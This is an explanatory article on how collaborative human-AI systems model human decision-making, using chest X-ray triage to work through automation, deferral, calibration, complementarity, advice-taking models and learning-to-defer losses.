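# Models of human decision-making in human-AI collaboration, and what happens when they are wrong

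## What a human model does in a collaborative system

In human-AI collaboration, people and an AI system share a task. Each may make some of the decisions, or both may contribute to every one. To divide the work, the system needs a prediction of what the people will do, and the part that supplies it is the human model. This can be an elaborate statistical model of one person's choices, a single number such as "radiologists get 90% of these right", or an unwritten assumption. The human model helps determine whether the AI alone, the person alone, or the person with the AI's help decides a given case.

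A clinic might have an AI and a few radiologists share the reading of chest X-rays. Most of the films show nothing wrong, and there are too few radiologists to read them all promptly. The AI estimates the probability that each film shows disease, called the AI assessment, and the clinic has to decide what happens next. Real hospitals are close to this position. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial, in which the software runs in the background without affecting care, at five sites of the UK's National Health Service. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) describes a "case allocation model" in which the AI handles some cases entirely, a radiologist handles others, and the two share the rest.

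### Four arrangements

For some films the clinic could let the AI's answer stand as the final decision, with no person involved. This is automation. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, examine a version for the UK in which the AI reports "normal" films by itself and the treating clinician can still ask for a radiologist's review. (UK radiation rules ruled this out when they wrote, because a human has to be the final signatory of a report.)

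A system needs a model of the radiologist even when it automates a film and no radiologist takes part. The case for automating the film is that the AI is at least as likely as a radiologist to read it correctly, or close enough that the time saved is worth the difference. The radiologist's reading never takes place, so the system has to predict how accurate it would have been. Automation also removes the evidence that could show this prediction is wrong. Nash and colleagues point out that the usual discrepancy audits are no longer possible once radiologists leave the reporting process. To check the AI, they suggest that radiologists report a random sample of the films it called normal. The same sample would show how well radiologists do on such films, provided they read them without seeing the AI's answer.

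The clinic could instead give the film to a radiologist and hide the AI's assessment. This is delegation without AI advice (computer scientists usually call delegation "deferral"). The system again needs an estimate of her accuracy on this film, but under the conditions the system itself creates, which may differ from those under which anyone measured her. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between telling a person what the AI predicted and telling them that it deferred. A radiologist who knows only that the AI deferred can still guess that the film is hard, and may look at it for longer.

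In delegation with AI advice, the radiologist sees the AI assessment, or some version of it, before she decides. Besides her unaided accuracy, the system must predict how often she will give up a wrong reading because the AI disagrees with it, and how often she will give up a right one. Her reliance is how far her decision follows the advice. Her response also depends on how the advice is worded and displayed. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, use the example of a physician who may rely more on a prediction shown with high confidence, and may review the case more carefully after a cautionary message. A system that can choose among several displays therefore needs to predict her behaviour under each.

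Gao and colleagues describe such a design as three choices: a rule *r* for whether a person gets the case, a rule *φ* for what the person sees, and a function *g* that combines the AI's and the person's answers into a final answer. When *r* = 0, the case is automated. When *r* = 1, the case is delegated, without advice if *φ* reveals nothing and with advice if *φ* reveals the assessment. In the simplest clinic, *g* returns the radiologist's answer.

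In the remaining arrangement, the person and the AI act together on a task that takes many steps, so it does not fit into one pass through those choices. RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* describes generative models that draft a report for a radiologist to review before signing. In a longer working session, the radiologist could strike out a finding, ask for last year's film and rewrite the conclusion, with the AI updating its draft after each change. A useful assistant would have last year's film ready before she asked, which requires predicting her next action and usually the goal behind it.

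In *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024), a person and an AI each move through their own environment and score only if both reach the same goal, a red star or a green triangle, within a time limit. If the AI wrongly predicts which goal the person is heading for, it can spend several moves going the wrong way. By then the person may have seen those moves and changed course in response, so an early error can change the behavior the AI has to predict next.

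### What calibration provides

In the first three arrangements, the allocation depends on comparing the AI's chance of being right on a case with the person's chance, with or without advice. The AI's chance is fairly easy to estimate if the AI is calibrated.

Probabilities are calibrated when they match frequencies. If the clinic collects 100 films that the AI rated at 70% for disease, about 70 of them should show disease. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) states the condition as Pr(ω = 1 | θ) = θ, where ω is the truth (1 for disease, 0 for none) and θ is the AI assessment. The AI's accuracy on a film is then the larger of θ and 1 − θ. At θ = 0.7, the better answer is "disease", which is right 70% of the time. At θ = 0.2, the better answer is "no disease", which is right 80% of the time.

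An AI can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for telling one patient from another. Suppose 10% of the clinic's films show disease and the AI rates every film at 10%. The AI is calibrated, because 10% of the films it rates at 10% show disease, but it gives every patient the same rating. An informative AI gives assessments closer to 0 and 1 while remaining calibrated.

A human model can be calibrated and still fail to identify the cases a person is likely to get wrong, which an allocation rule needs. For example, a model that predicts "90% likely to be right" for every film a radiologist reads is calibrated if she gets 90% right overall, but it can't distinguish the films she is likely to misread from the rest. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) note that an algorithm's score gives a natural measure of its uncertainty on a case, and that nothing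 comparably natural exists for human error.

### The human model inside a fixed rule

Many systems avoid the problem, or appear to, by using a fixed rule that sends uncertain cases to a doctor. Such a rule can run without any information about the doctors. Bondi and colleagues trace the idea to Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) describes the classic form, in which the classifier's confidence score determines which cases go to a person.

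Sending uncertain cases to a human assumes that the human will do better than the AI on those cases. If an AI reads 100 films and is uncertain about 20, it might get 78 of the 80 clear films right and 12 of the uncertain ones, for a total of 90. The clinic then sends the 20 uncertain films to a radiologist. If she reads 17 of them correctly, the total rises to 95. But perhaps the AI was uncertain because the films are blurred, which makes them hard for her to read too. If she reads only 10 correctly, the total falls to 88, and the clinic has used her time to get a worse result than the AI alone. The rule helps only if she gets more than 12 of the 20 right. Her average accuracy over all films doesn't show whether she will, because the films she receives are the ones the AI found uncertain, and those may be harder for her than most.

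Raghu and colleagues give a notation that makes the assumption exact. Let *f*(*x*) be the expected human error on case *x* and *g*(*x*) the algorithm's. Their triage score is *f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*), and the algorithm should take the cases with the highest scores, where it improves most on the person. The simplest stand-in for *g* is *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the algorithm's score between 0 and 1. This peaks at 0.25 when *m* is 0.5 and falls to 0.09 when *m* is 0.1 or 0.9. A rule that sorts films by *m*(1 − *m*) alone produces the same order as the triage score if *f* is the same for every film. Assuming that the radiologist finds all films equally hard is itself a human model, and a rather implausible one. The rule can still order the films correctly when that assumption is false, as long as her error rises more slowly than the algorithm's as the films get harder, but somebody would have to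 check that it does.

More careful rules make different assumptions about people. Bondi and colleagues defer to a human whenever the AI's score falls between two cut-offs. They choose the cut-offs from data that include past human labels, so their human model is a record of what people did before. They observe that most earlier work on deferral assumed that people behave the same in a human-AI team as they do alone. Learning to defer, which trains the rule for sending cases to people on examples of human answers, can make the same assumption. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* evaluates a workflow in which a case goes to a second human reader whenever the AI and the first reader disagree. This makes sense only if the second reader does well on the disputed mammograms in particular.

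*READY or Not* (2026), a paper on qualifying AI agents for use in companies, points out that a system's deferral rate doesn't show what happens to the cases it defers.

### Complementarity

People usually share work with an AI in the hope of complementarity, which means that the two together do better than either would alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) defines complementarity as the accuracy of the final decision exceeding both the AI's accuracy and the person's.

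Suppose the AI that gets 90 of 100 films right works with a radiologist who gets 84 right on her own. A team score of 86 would mean that the AI had helped her, which Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call augmentation in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. Complementarity would require a score of at least 91, because the team must also outperform the AI alone.

Whether 91 is within reach depends on which films each of them gets wrong. The two accuracies are compatible with very different patterns:

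| Films out of 100 | She shares all the AI's errors | They share no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 84 | 74 |
| Only the AI right | 6 | 16 |
| Only the radiologist right | 0 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Best possible team score | 90 | 100 |

(The last row assumes that the team keeps any answer on which the two agree.) In the middle column, complementarity is impossible because the AI is right whenever it and the radiologist disagree. In the right-hand column, the team could do much better than either one alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) accordingly treats both accuracy and the correlation between human and AI errors as conditions for any gain.

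Room for improvement does not guarantee improvement. In the right-hand column, the radiologist and the AI disagree on 26 films, and the team has to settle more than 16 of those correctly to beat the AI. Tossing a coin would settle about 13 correctly, for a total of 87. Under delegation with advice, the radiologist settles the disagreements. If she keeps her correct reading on 8 of the AI's 10 errors, and keeps a wrong reading on 3 of the 16 films where the AI was right, the team scores 90 + 8 − 3 = 95. If those numbers are 4 and 8 instead, it scores 86. Under delegation without advice, the system has to decide who reads each film before she has looked at it, using only its prediction of where she will be right. In either arrangement, a poor human model can lose the whole gain even though the radiologist and the AI are as accurate as before.

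### Three ways for the prediction to be wrong

The first cause of error is too little data. If a new radiologist has read ten films of a rare condition and got nine right, their true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 70% or as high as 97%. More films of the same kind would narrow the range.

The second is the wrong form of model. Statisticians call a model misspecified when its assumed form cannot match the person's real behaviour, however much data is used to fit it. For example, a radiologist who reads equal numbers of adults' and children's films might get 95% of the adults' right and 65% of the children's. A model that gives each radiologist a single accuracy will estimate hers at 80%. Ten thousand more films would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be too low for every adult and too high for every child. In tasks with many steps, the assumed form is often an assumption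 about what the person knows. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies a robot that assists someone who is still learning, where the designer may have assumed the wrong kind of learner or a person with nothing left to learn.

The third is that the person has changed since the data were collected. A radiologist who takes a course on lung nodules after the clinic assesses her may start to catch shadows that the model predicts she will miss. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) formally models such a case, in which the algorithm starts with a correct estimate of how a person weighs the evidence, but the estimate becomes outdated as the person learns. People can also get worse at a task or change in other ways, and sometimes the system is the cause, as Nash and colleagues fear for radiologists who no longer see normal films.

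The distinction matters in practice because the remedies conflict. More data fixes a shortage but not a misspecified model. If the person has changed, old records can make the model worse by outweighing the few recent ones that describe her as she is now. Yet all three problems produce the same symptom, a gap between predicted and actual behaviour. *The worst of both worlds* (2022), which compares errors in psychology with errors in machine learning, notes that it can be difficult to tell whether an unexpected error comes from a change in the world or from a fault in the learning process. How the gap changes can offer clues to its cause, though a busy clinic may have all three problems at once. A gap due to scarce data tends to shrink as records accumulate, one due to the wrong form levels off above zero, and one due to change tends to grow with the age of the records.

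An error in the human model matters when it changes who gets the task. Suppose the model estimates that a radiologist has a 92% chance of reading a certain film correctly, when her true chance is 88%. If the AI's chance is 80%, the film still goes to the better reader, but if it is 90%, the film goes to her when it should go to the AI. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) discuss the effect of model errors on a related problem, inferring what people want from how they behave. They argue that if small errors in a human model can produce catastrophic errors in the result, the whole approach seems doomed, since no model of people will ever be perfect. If the result improves as the model does, however, working on better models is worthwhile. Dividing work between people and AI raises the same concern, so a designer needs to know how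 accurate the human model must be and what can be done without a good one.

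## Models of how people judge cases and take advice

The simplest human model predicts only whether a person will judge a case correctly. Others predict whether the person will take the AI's advice, or how likely they will think each answer is after seeing that advice. Models that cover more of the decision need more kinds of data and rely on more assumptions that could be wrong.

### Predicting who is right

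An accuracy model takes a description of a case, *x*, and gives the probability that the person judges it correctly. For the clinic's chest films, *x* could include the patient's age, the image quality and the radiologist's name. Fitting the model requires films that radiologists have read without advice, plus each patient's true diagnosis, which may come only from a later scan or a biopsy.

Two people with the same probability of being right can make different mistakes. Suppose two radiologists each read 100 films, 10 of which show disease. The first finds 8 of the 10 and correctly clears 81 of the 90 healthy patients. The second finds 5 and clears 84. Both are right 89 times, but the first misses two sick patients and the second misses five. A confusion matrix, which is a table of the true condition against the answer given, records this difference. It also shows how often a given answer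 is wrong. When the first radiologist reports no disease, she is wrong 2 times in 83, while the second is wrong 5 times in 89.

When the correct answers take a long time to become known, a designer can start by modelling what people will answer. Wang, Lu and Yin (2022), in *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, did this for loans. They asked 211 people to predict, without any AI, whether the applicants in 40 loan applications each would default, and how sure they were. For each application they averaged the answers, then trained a neural network to predict the average from the applicant's details. On applications held back from training, the network predicted the average person's verdict correctly 78% of the time, and its estimate of the average confidence was off by about 6 percentage points. Comparing such predictions with the loans' outcomes would turn this into a model of people's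 accuracy.

But the average may not describe any actual person. If half the people are sure an applicant will default and half are sure he will repay, their average estimate is about a 50% chance of default, which none of them believes.

An accuracy model also has no input for advice, so it can't predict what a radiologist will do once she sees the AI's assessment.

### Predicting whether people take advice

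An acceptance model predicts how likely a person is to adopt an AI's recommendation, given that recommendation and her own judgement. *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* (Mahmood, Lu and Yin, 2024) uses a simple version to train an AI to suit its users. The person has a confidence *C* in her own answer and a threshold *τ*. She keeps her answer if *C* is above *τ* and otherwise takes the AI's. With a threshold of 75%, a radiologist who is 70% sure follows the AI, and one who is 80% sure keeps her own answer.

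Few people are that consistent, so Mahmood and colleagues also let the threshold vary from case to case. The chance that she takes the advice is 1 − *F*(*C*), where *F*(*C*) is the probability that her threshold is below her confidence, *C*. If her thresholds are spread evenly between 50% and 100%, she takes the advice 80% of the time when she is 60% sure and 20% when she is 90% sure.

Fitting this rule requires recording a radiologist's answer and her confidence before she sees the advice. The rule depends on her confidence, which may have little to do with her accuracy. Mahmood and colleagues note that people often overestimate or underestimate their own ability, and under this rule a radiologist who is confidently wrong will keep the answers she ought to give up. The rule also doesn't include the AI's confidence, so a recommendation that the AI gives at 55% confidence has the same effect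 as one it gives at 99%.

Wang and colleagues put the AI's confidence in. In their model the person first works out what accepting and rejecting are worth, then picks one with some randomness, favouring the better option. Suppose she gains 1 for a correct decision and loses *β* for a wrong one, and the AI is right with probability *q*. There are only two possible answers, so rejecting the AI's means giving the other one. The expected values are:

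- accept: *q* − *β*(1 − *q*) = (1 + *β*)*q* − *β*
- reject: (1 − *q*) − *βq* = 1 − (1 + *β*)*q*

Accepting the advice is better than rejecting it by (1 + *β*)(2*q* − 1). This difference is never negative, because a calibrated AI that recommends the likelier of two answers is always at least 50% sure of it. Someone who relied only on the AI's stated confidence would therefore have no reason to reject its advice, however large the penalty. People do reject it, so their decisions must also reflect either noise or their own opinions.

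To find out which, Wang and colleagues collected decisions from 404 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker judged 40 loan applications and saw the AI's prediction and its calibrated confidence. Workers earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost either 5 or 20 for a wrong one, depending on their group. Nobody learned during the task whether an answer had been right. Models that used only the AI's output predicted these decisions worse than an ordinary logistic regression did. Predictions improved when the researchers added an estimate of the worker's own opinion from the network trained on the earlier 211 people. Workers facing the larger penalty trusted the AI less and relied more on their own judgement.

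Even the best of these models only matched the logistic regression on average, although its performance varied less. The theory mainly added an explanation of why people accept or reject the AI's advice, and that explanation relies on an estimate of the worker's own opinion, because workers never gave their answers before seeing the AI's. As a result, the model cannot distinguish a worker who noticed something the average person would miss from one acting at random.

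Wang and colleagues also tried a model in which people sometimes repeat their previous choice out of a general trust or distrust of the AI. The fitted probability of doing so was zero. This may be due to the experiment's design, since the workers got no feedback from which to learn whether to trust the AI.

### Trust that changes with experience

Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, gave people that feedback. Their 245 subjects, also from Mechanical Turk, guessed from seven facts about a person whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each subject did 20 of these tasks with an AI that was right on exactly 15. After each task, subjects learned whether the decision had been correct.

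The researchers modelled the decisions with a hidden Markov model. This type of model treats a person as being in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly, with some probability of moving to another state before each new case. Here the states stand for levels of trust. The model has to estimate:

- the probability of starting in each state, given the subject's background and the first case;
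- the probability of moving between states, given the new case and how the last decision turned out;
- the probability of accepting the advice in each state, again given the case and the last outcome.

Fitting the model means finding the probabilities that make the recorded decisions most likely. The model worked best with three states. Once fitted, it predicted the decisions of new subjects better than several alternatives, including general machine-learning methods and a version of Wang and colleagues' cost-benefit model in which people estimate the AI's accuracy from its recent record. When Li and colleagues removed the outcome of the previous task from either the trust step or the acceptance step, predictions got clearly worse. Removing the details of the current case worsened them less.

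In the fitted model, subjects in the highest trust state were about 15 percentage points more likely to stay there if the advice they had just accepted was right than if it was wrong, as one would expect. But in the lowest state, subjects who had accepted good advice were about 19 points *more* likely to stay there than those who had accepted bad advice, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of trust. Li and colleagues named the states according to how often people in them accept advice, so "high trust" in this model means a strong tendency to accept advice, whatever the cause.

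The model needs a long run of decisions from each person, with prompt feedback on every one. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it may not carry over to settings without immediate feedback. A radiologist, for example, may wait months to learn whether a film she judged normal was in fact normal. The study also used laypeople on a task that needs no expertise, and didn't show them the AI's confidence.

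Acceptance models also depend on the kind of help the AI gives. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) distinguishes between an AI that gives its recommendation at the start, one that gives it later, and one that shows only an explanation, such as which features of the case matter most. The models above do not apply to the explanation-only design, because it offers no recommendation to accept or reject.

### Predicting what people believe after advice

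A radiologist who thinks disease is 20% likely might move to 40% after seeing the AI's assessment. Her verdict is still "no disease", so an acceptance model records that she ignored the advice. A belief-combination model predicts the 40%. Its inputs are the AI's assessment *x* and the person's own signal *s*, which is the probability of disease that her own evidence supports. (From here on, *x* means the AI's assessment and no longer the description of a case.)

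Bayes' rule gives the correct way to combine the two. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4, and 0.2 is odds of 1/4. Start with the odds before any evidence, then multiply by the strength of each piece of evidence. The logarithm of the odds, written logit, turns the multiplication into addition. If *φ* is the share of all films that show disease, and the two pieces of evidence are independent once the truth is fixed, then

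logit *p* = logit *x* + logit *s* − logit *φ*

The last term corrects for counting the base rate *φ* twice, since *x* and *s* each include it. When half the films show disease, logit *φ* is zero and the term disappears.

People don't necessarily give each source its proper weight. The economist David Grether proposed a model in 1980 that lets the weights vary, and Agarwal and colleagues use a short form of it:

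logit *p* = *b*·logit *x* + *c*·logit *s*

Here *b* is the weight on the AI's assessment and *c* is the weight on the person's own signal. With a base rate of one half and independent evidence, Bayes' rule sets both to 1. A *b* below 1 means the person underuses the AI's assessment, which Agarwal and colleagues call AI neglect. A *c* above 1 means she treats her own evidence as stronger than it is, which they call overconfidence.

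They report estimates of *b* = 0.26 and *c* = 0.87 for professional radiologists in an experiment that Agarwal and others published in 2023. For online participants who checked facts with an AI's help, the estimates are *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 1.6.

If the AI's assessment is 0.9 and the person's own evidence points to 0.2, the log-odds are 2.20 and −1.39. Under Bayes' rule they add up to 0.81, a probability of 0.69, so the AI's verdict is the right one. With the radiologists' weights, the sum is 0.26 × 2.20 − 0.87 × 1.39 = −0.63, a probability of 0.35. With the fact-checkers' weights, it is 0.8 × 2.20 − 1.6 × 1.39 = −0.46, a probability of 0.39. Both probabilities are below 0.5, so both groups wrongly overrule the AI.

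The reasons become visible when one of the two sources has nothing to say, which in this formula means a probability of 0.5:

| AI's assessment *x* | Person's own signal *s* | Bayes' rule | Radiologists | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

When they have no evidence of their own, the fact-checkers come close to the AI's 0.9, while the radiologists only reach 0.64. Without the AI, the radiologists judge their own evidence about correctly, but the fact-checkers read evidence that implies a 20% chance as if it implied 10%. So the radiologists underuse the AI because they discount its advice. The fact-checkers take the advice fairly seriously, but they overrate their own knowledge so much that it outweighs the advice.

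A designer who fitted the model to radiologists and applied it to fact-checkers would get the first row nearly right and the other two badly wrong. The error would be worst on cases where people have little to go on, which is where the AI could help most. Agarwal and colleagues hypothesize that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. The two experiments also differed in the task, the AI and how the researchers estimated people's signals, and any of these could account for part of the gap.

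The short formula omits the base rate. About 65% of the statements in the fact-checking experiment were true, so the two weights may have absorbed some of the base rate's effect. The formula also does not account for whether the person and the AI are looking at the same evidence. Suppose both rate a film at 0.8 because both noticed the same shadow and nothing else. The right answer is still 0.8, but someone who gives both opinions full weight, with a base rate of one half, multiplies odds of 4 by odds of 4 and gets 0.94. Amin and colleagues call this correlation neglect, and show that it can make a person's decisions worse even when the AI's signal is informative. In their model, a weak AI does harm when its information partly overlaps with the person's, because she counts the shared part twice. A stronger AI can outweigh that harm.

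A low *b* is therefore ambiguous. A radiologist who gives the AI little weight may distrust it without good reason, or may know that it mostly repeats what she can see. Agarwal and colleagues checked this for the fact-checkers by estimating the correct combination with and without assuming independence. The two estimates were very similar, so overlap explains little of what those participants did.

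Wang and colleagues' acceptance model includes a model of how a person combines her own opinion with the AI's. They tried four ways of combining the two, from simple averaging to Bayes' rule. The best shrinks both opinions towards 50% and then applies Bayes' rule. In log-odds, this is the Grether form with *b* and *c* forced to be equal. That restriction fits neither the radiologists nor the fact-checkers, though Wang and colleagues soften it by using the person's own opinion again when they model whether she accepts the AI's advice.

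### General models of human choice

All of these models start from a researcher's idea of how people decide. The alternative is to train one large model on as many human choices as possible and have it learn the patterns from them. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025, introduced Centaur, the best-known attempt. Centaur is an existing language model trained further on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. Given a description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far, Centaur predicts the next choice.

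The model predicted the behaviour of participants who were not in its training data better than existing cognitive models did. Its developers also report that it kept working when they changed the story around a task, altered the task's structure, or moved to an entirely new domain. If that holds up outside the laboratory, a designer could get a rough model of how people will behave on a new task before collecting any data on it.

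One good reason for doubt is that the model may be predicting choices without understanding the task. People in laboratory tasks repeat themselves, so a program that has seen someone's last 50 choices can often guess the 51st from those alone. Good predictions for new participants don't rule this out. A more direct test would be to remove the task description and measure how much less accurate the predictions become.

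Psych-101 leans heavily towards participants from Western, educated and rich countries, contains little information about individual differences, and excludes experiments that can't be put into words. Describing a chest film in words would lose much of the information a radiologist uses. Centaur is also a poor source of explanations, because nobody can work out a theory of participants' behaviour from its billions of parameters.

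Centaur's developers respond to the complaint about explanation by using the model as a benchmark for simpler ones. In one example, participants chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and follow the most reliable expert when there is a tie. This rule fitted better than the three strategies in the original study, but it scored 181.7 on a measure of fit where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then examined the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, and found that people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. Replacing the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations lowered the score to 71.7.

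Comparing a simple model with a more general one is a practical way to detect whether the simple model is misspecified. The simple model's errors could be noise that no model would predict. But if the general model correctly predicts the cases the simple one gets wrong, the simple one probably has the wrong form, and those cases show where to look for the problem. This works only if the general model is good at the task in question, which researchers would first have to establish for radiology.

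### Telling distrust from overconfidence

Even with unlimited records of whether people were right, researchers can't tell someone who distrusts the AI from someone who is overconfident. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, because both explanations predict exactly the same data.

Suppose two radiologists see the same evidence in every film. One has *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, so she judges her own evidence correctly but gives the AI half the weight it deserves. The other has *b* = 1 and *c* = 2, so she takes the AI at face value but doubles the weight of her own evidence. The second radiologist's log-odds are always exactly twice the first's, so their probabilities fall on the same side of 50%. They therefore give the same verdict on every film, and their accuracy is identical at every level of the AI's assessment. For example, with the AI at 0.9 and their own evidence at 0.2,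 the first believes there is a 43% chance of disease and the second 36%, and both write "no disease".

The verdict depends only on the ratio *c*/*b*, which is 2 for both of these radiologists. Published estimates also put it at 2 for the fact-checkers, and at about 3.3 for the real radiologists. Suppose a person judges from her own evidence that the probability of disease is 0.2. Under Bayes' rule with a base rate of one half, she should change her verdict once the AI's assessment passes 0.80. With a ratio of 2, she changes it only once the assessment passes 0.94, and with a ratio of 3.3, only once it passes 0.99. A designer can learn this ratio from people's verdicts, and for some purposes the ratio is all the designer needs.

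The difference starts to matter when the decision changes. Suppose the clinic decides to order a scan whenever a radiologist thinks disease is at least 10% likely. If the probability of disease is 50% according to the AI and 20% on the radiologist's own evidence, the distrustful radiologist believes 20% and orders the scan, while the overconfident one believes 6% and sends the patient home. A model that assumed the wrong explanation would mispredict what the radiologist does here, even though it matched every past verdict.

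The same ambiguity can be harder to see in a more elaborate model. In the version that Wang and colleagues interpret, one parameter (*γ*) shrinks both opinions towards 50% before they are merged, and another (*k*) distorts the merged probability. Both parameters multiply the log-odds, so they affect the final belief only through their product. Wang and colleagues report *k* = 1.99 for people facing the small penalty and 0.63 for those facing the large one, and conclude that the two groups distort probabilities in opposite ways. That conclusion can't be drawn from decisions to accept or reject, because a different *k* with a different *γ* could have produced the same beliefs. Their comparison of the final beliefs doesn't have this problem.

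To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to know people's verdicts, what they thought before the advice, and how likely they considered each answer afterwards. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance in a way that assumes the person's own prediction is known before she sees the AI's. Having both predictions also gives a benchmark, which is how accurate someone would be if they combined the two perfectly. However, asking people to commit to an answer first may make them slower to abandon it.

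In the 2023 radiology experiment, each participant assessed the same case with and without the AI. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this repetition with the fact-checkers. They started with participants who got no AI advice and reported a probability that each statement was true. If statements rated at 80% were true only 65% of the time, a report of 80% reflected a signal of 0.65. This gave the distribution of people's signals without advice. Then, for each level of the AI's assessment, the researchers matched this distribution by rank to the beliefs reported by participants who saw that assessment, pairing the strongest signals with the highest beliefs and so on down. The resulting curve shows which belief follows from each combination of signal and assessment.

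The matching works only if a stronger signal always leads to a higher reported belief and everyone combines evidence by the same rule. Advice may also make people try less hard, so the researchers' measures of effort (time spent, use of outside sources and clicks on a search link) must capture any such effect on the signals. If people who saw a confident AI spent just as long reading the statement but thought about it less, the estimates would be inaccurate.

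On these assumptions, the fact-checkers' beliefs moved far too much with their own signals and only a little too weakly with the AI's. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that removing the neglect of the AI would raise accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and removing the overconfidence would raise it by 1.7, while perfect use of both sources would raise it by 2.2. They hadn't preregistered this part of the analysis, which is a reason to repeat it. If it is right, teaching these participants how reliable the AI was would barely have improved their accuracy. Showing them how often they were wrong when they felt sure might have helped much more, but the experiment didn't test this.

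## How predicted human accuracy decides who gets a case, and what an error costs

If a clinic can predict how often a radiologist will be right about a film, it can compare that with the AI's accuracy and give the film to whichever is likely to do better. Learning to defer trains such a rule from examples. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) presents a version that many later papers build on.

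### The loss and the best rule

The training data hold three things for each past film: its description *x* (*x* is the case again here, not the AI's assessment), the true diagnosis *y*, and the radiologist's answer *m*. The system has a classifier *h*, which produces a diagnosis, and a rule *r*, which is 0 when the AI decides and 1 when the radiologist does. Mozannar and Sontag's loss is

*L*(*h*, *r*) = average of [ 1(*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*)·1(*r*(*x*) = 0) + 1(*m* ≠ *y*)·1(*r*(*x*) = 1) ]

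where 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Each film therefore adds 1 to the total when whoever decides it is wrong. The AI's mistakes on films that go to the radiologist cost nothing.

The best rule follows directly. If the AI decides a film, it should give the most probable diagnosis, which is right with probability max P(*y* | *x*). If the radiologist decides, she is right with probability P(*m* = *y* | *x*). The loss is smallest when each film goes to whichever has the higher probability, so the rule is to defer when

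P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max P(*y* | *x*)

Both probabilities are averages over all films that look the same to the system. The radiologist may have spoken to the patient, or know something else that *x* leaves out, and this can make her more accurate than any classifier that sees only *x*. (Such hidden information also makes records of past decisions harder to learn from.)

### Training the AI and the rule together

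The simplest way to apply the rule is to estimate the two probabilities separately. Raghu and colleagues train a classifier, train another model to predict whether the person will be right, and compare the two models' outputs. Statisticians call this a plug-in rule because it uses estimates in place of the true probabilities.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, the plug-in rule reaches the best possible loss. Mozannar and Sontag object that real classifiers are limited, and that one trained without regard to the radiologist will use some of its capacity on films she would read anyway. The radiologist in the earlier example reads equal numbers of adults' and children's films and gets 95% and 65% of them right. A small AI trained on everything might get 80% of each right. If she reads the adults' films and the AI reads the children's, the clinic gets 87.5% right. If the same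 AI could concentrate on children's films, it might get 92% of those right and only 60% of the adults'. The clinic's total would then rise to 93.5%, because she still reads the adults' films.

To get this specialisation, the classifier and the rule have to learn together. The loss above is hard to train on because it only counts errors. A small adjustment to a neural network usually changes no decision, so the count stays the same whichever direction the adjustment takes. Mozannar and Sontag replace this count with a surrogate loss, a smoother function with the same best solution.

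They treat "defer" as one more possible answer. For a film that shows either disease or no disease, the network produces three positive shares that add up to 1: *p*(disease), *p*(healthy) and *p*(defer). The system follows the largest. The surrogate loss on one film is

−log *p*(*y*) − 1(*m* = *y*)·log *p*(defer)

The negative logarithm is zero when a share is 1 and grows without limit as the share approaches zero. The first term therefore pushes the network to put a large share on the true diagnosis, as ordinary training does. The second term rewards a large share on "defer", but only for films that the radiologist read correctly. For those films the two terms compete, because the shares can't add up to more than 1. For films she misread, putting a share on "defer" has no benefit.

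Averaging over many similar films shows how the competition ends. Suppose 80% of them show disease and the radiologist reads 90% of them correctly. The average loss is

−0.8·log *p*(disease) − 0.2·log *p*(healthy) − 0.9·log *p*(defer)

An expression like this is smallest when the shares are proportional to their weights. The weights add up to 1.9, so the best shares are 0.8/1.9 = 0.42, 0.2/1.9 = 0.11 and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47. "Defer" has the largest share, so the films go to the radiologist. Dividing by 1.9 doesn't change the order, so comparing the shares gives the same decision as comparing 0.9 with 0.8. Mozannar and Sontag prove that any network that minimises the surrogate over all possible functions also follows the best rule.

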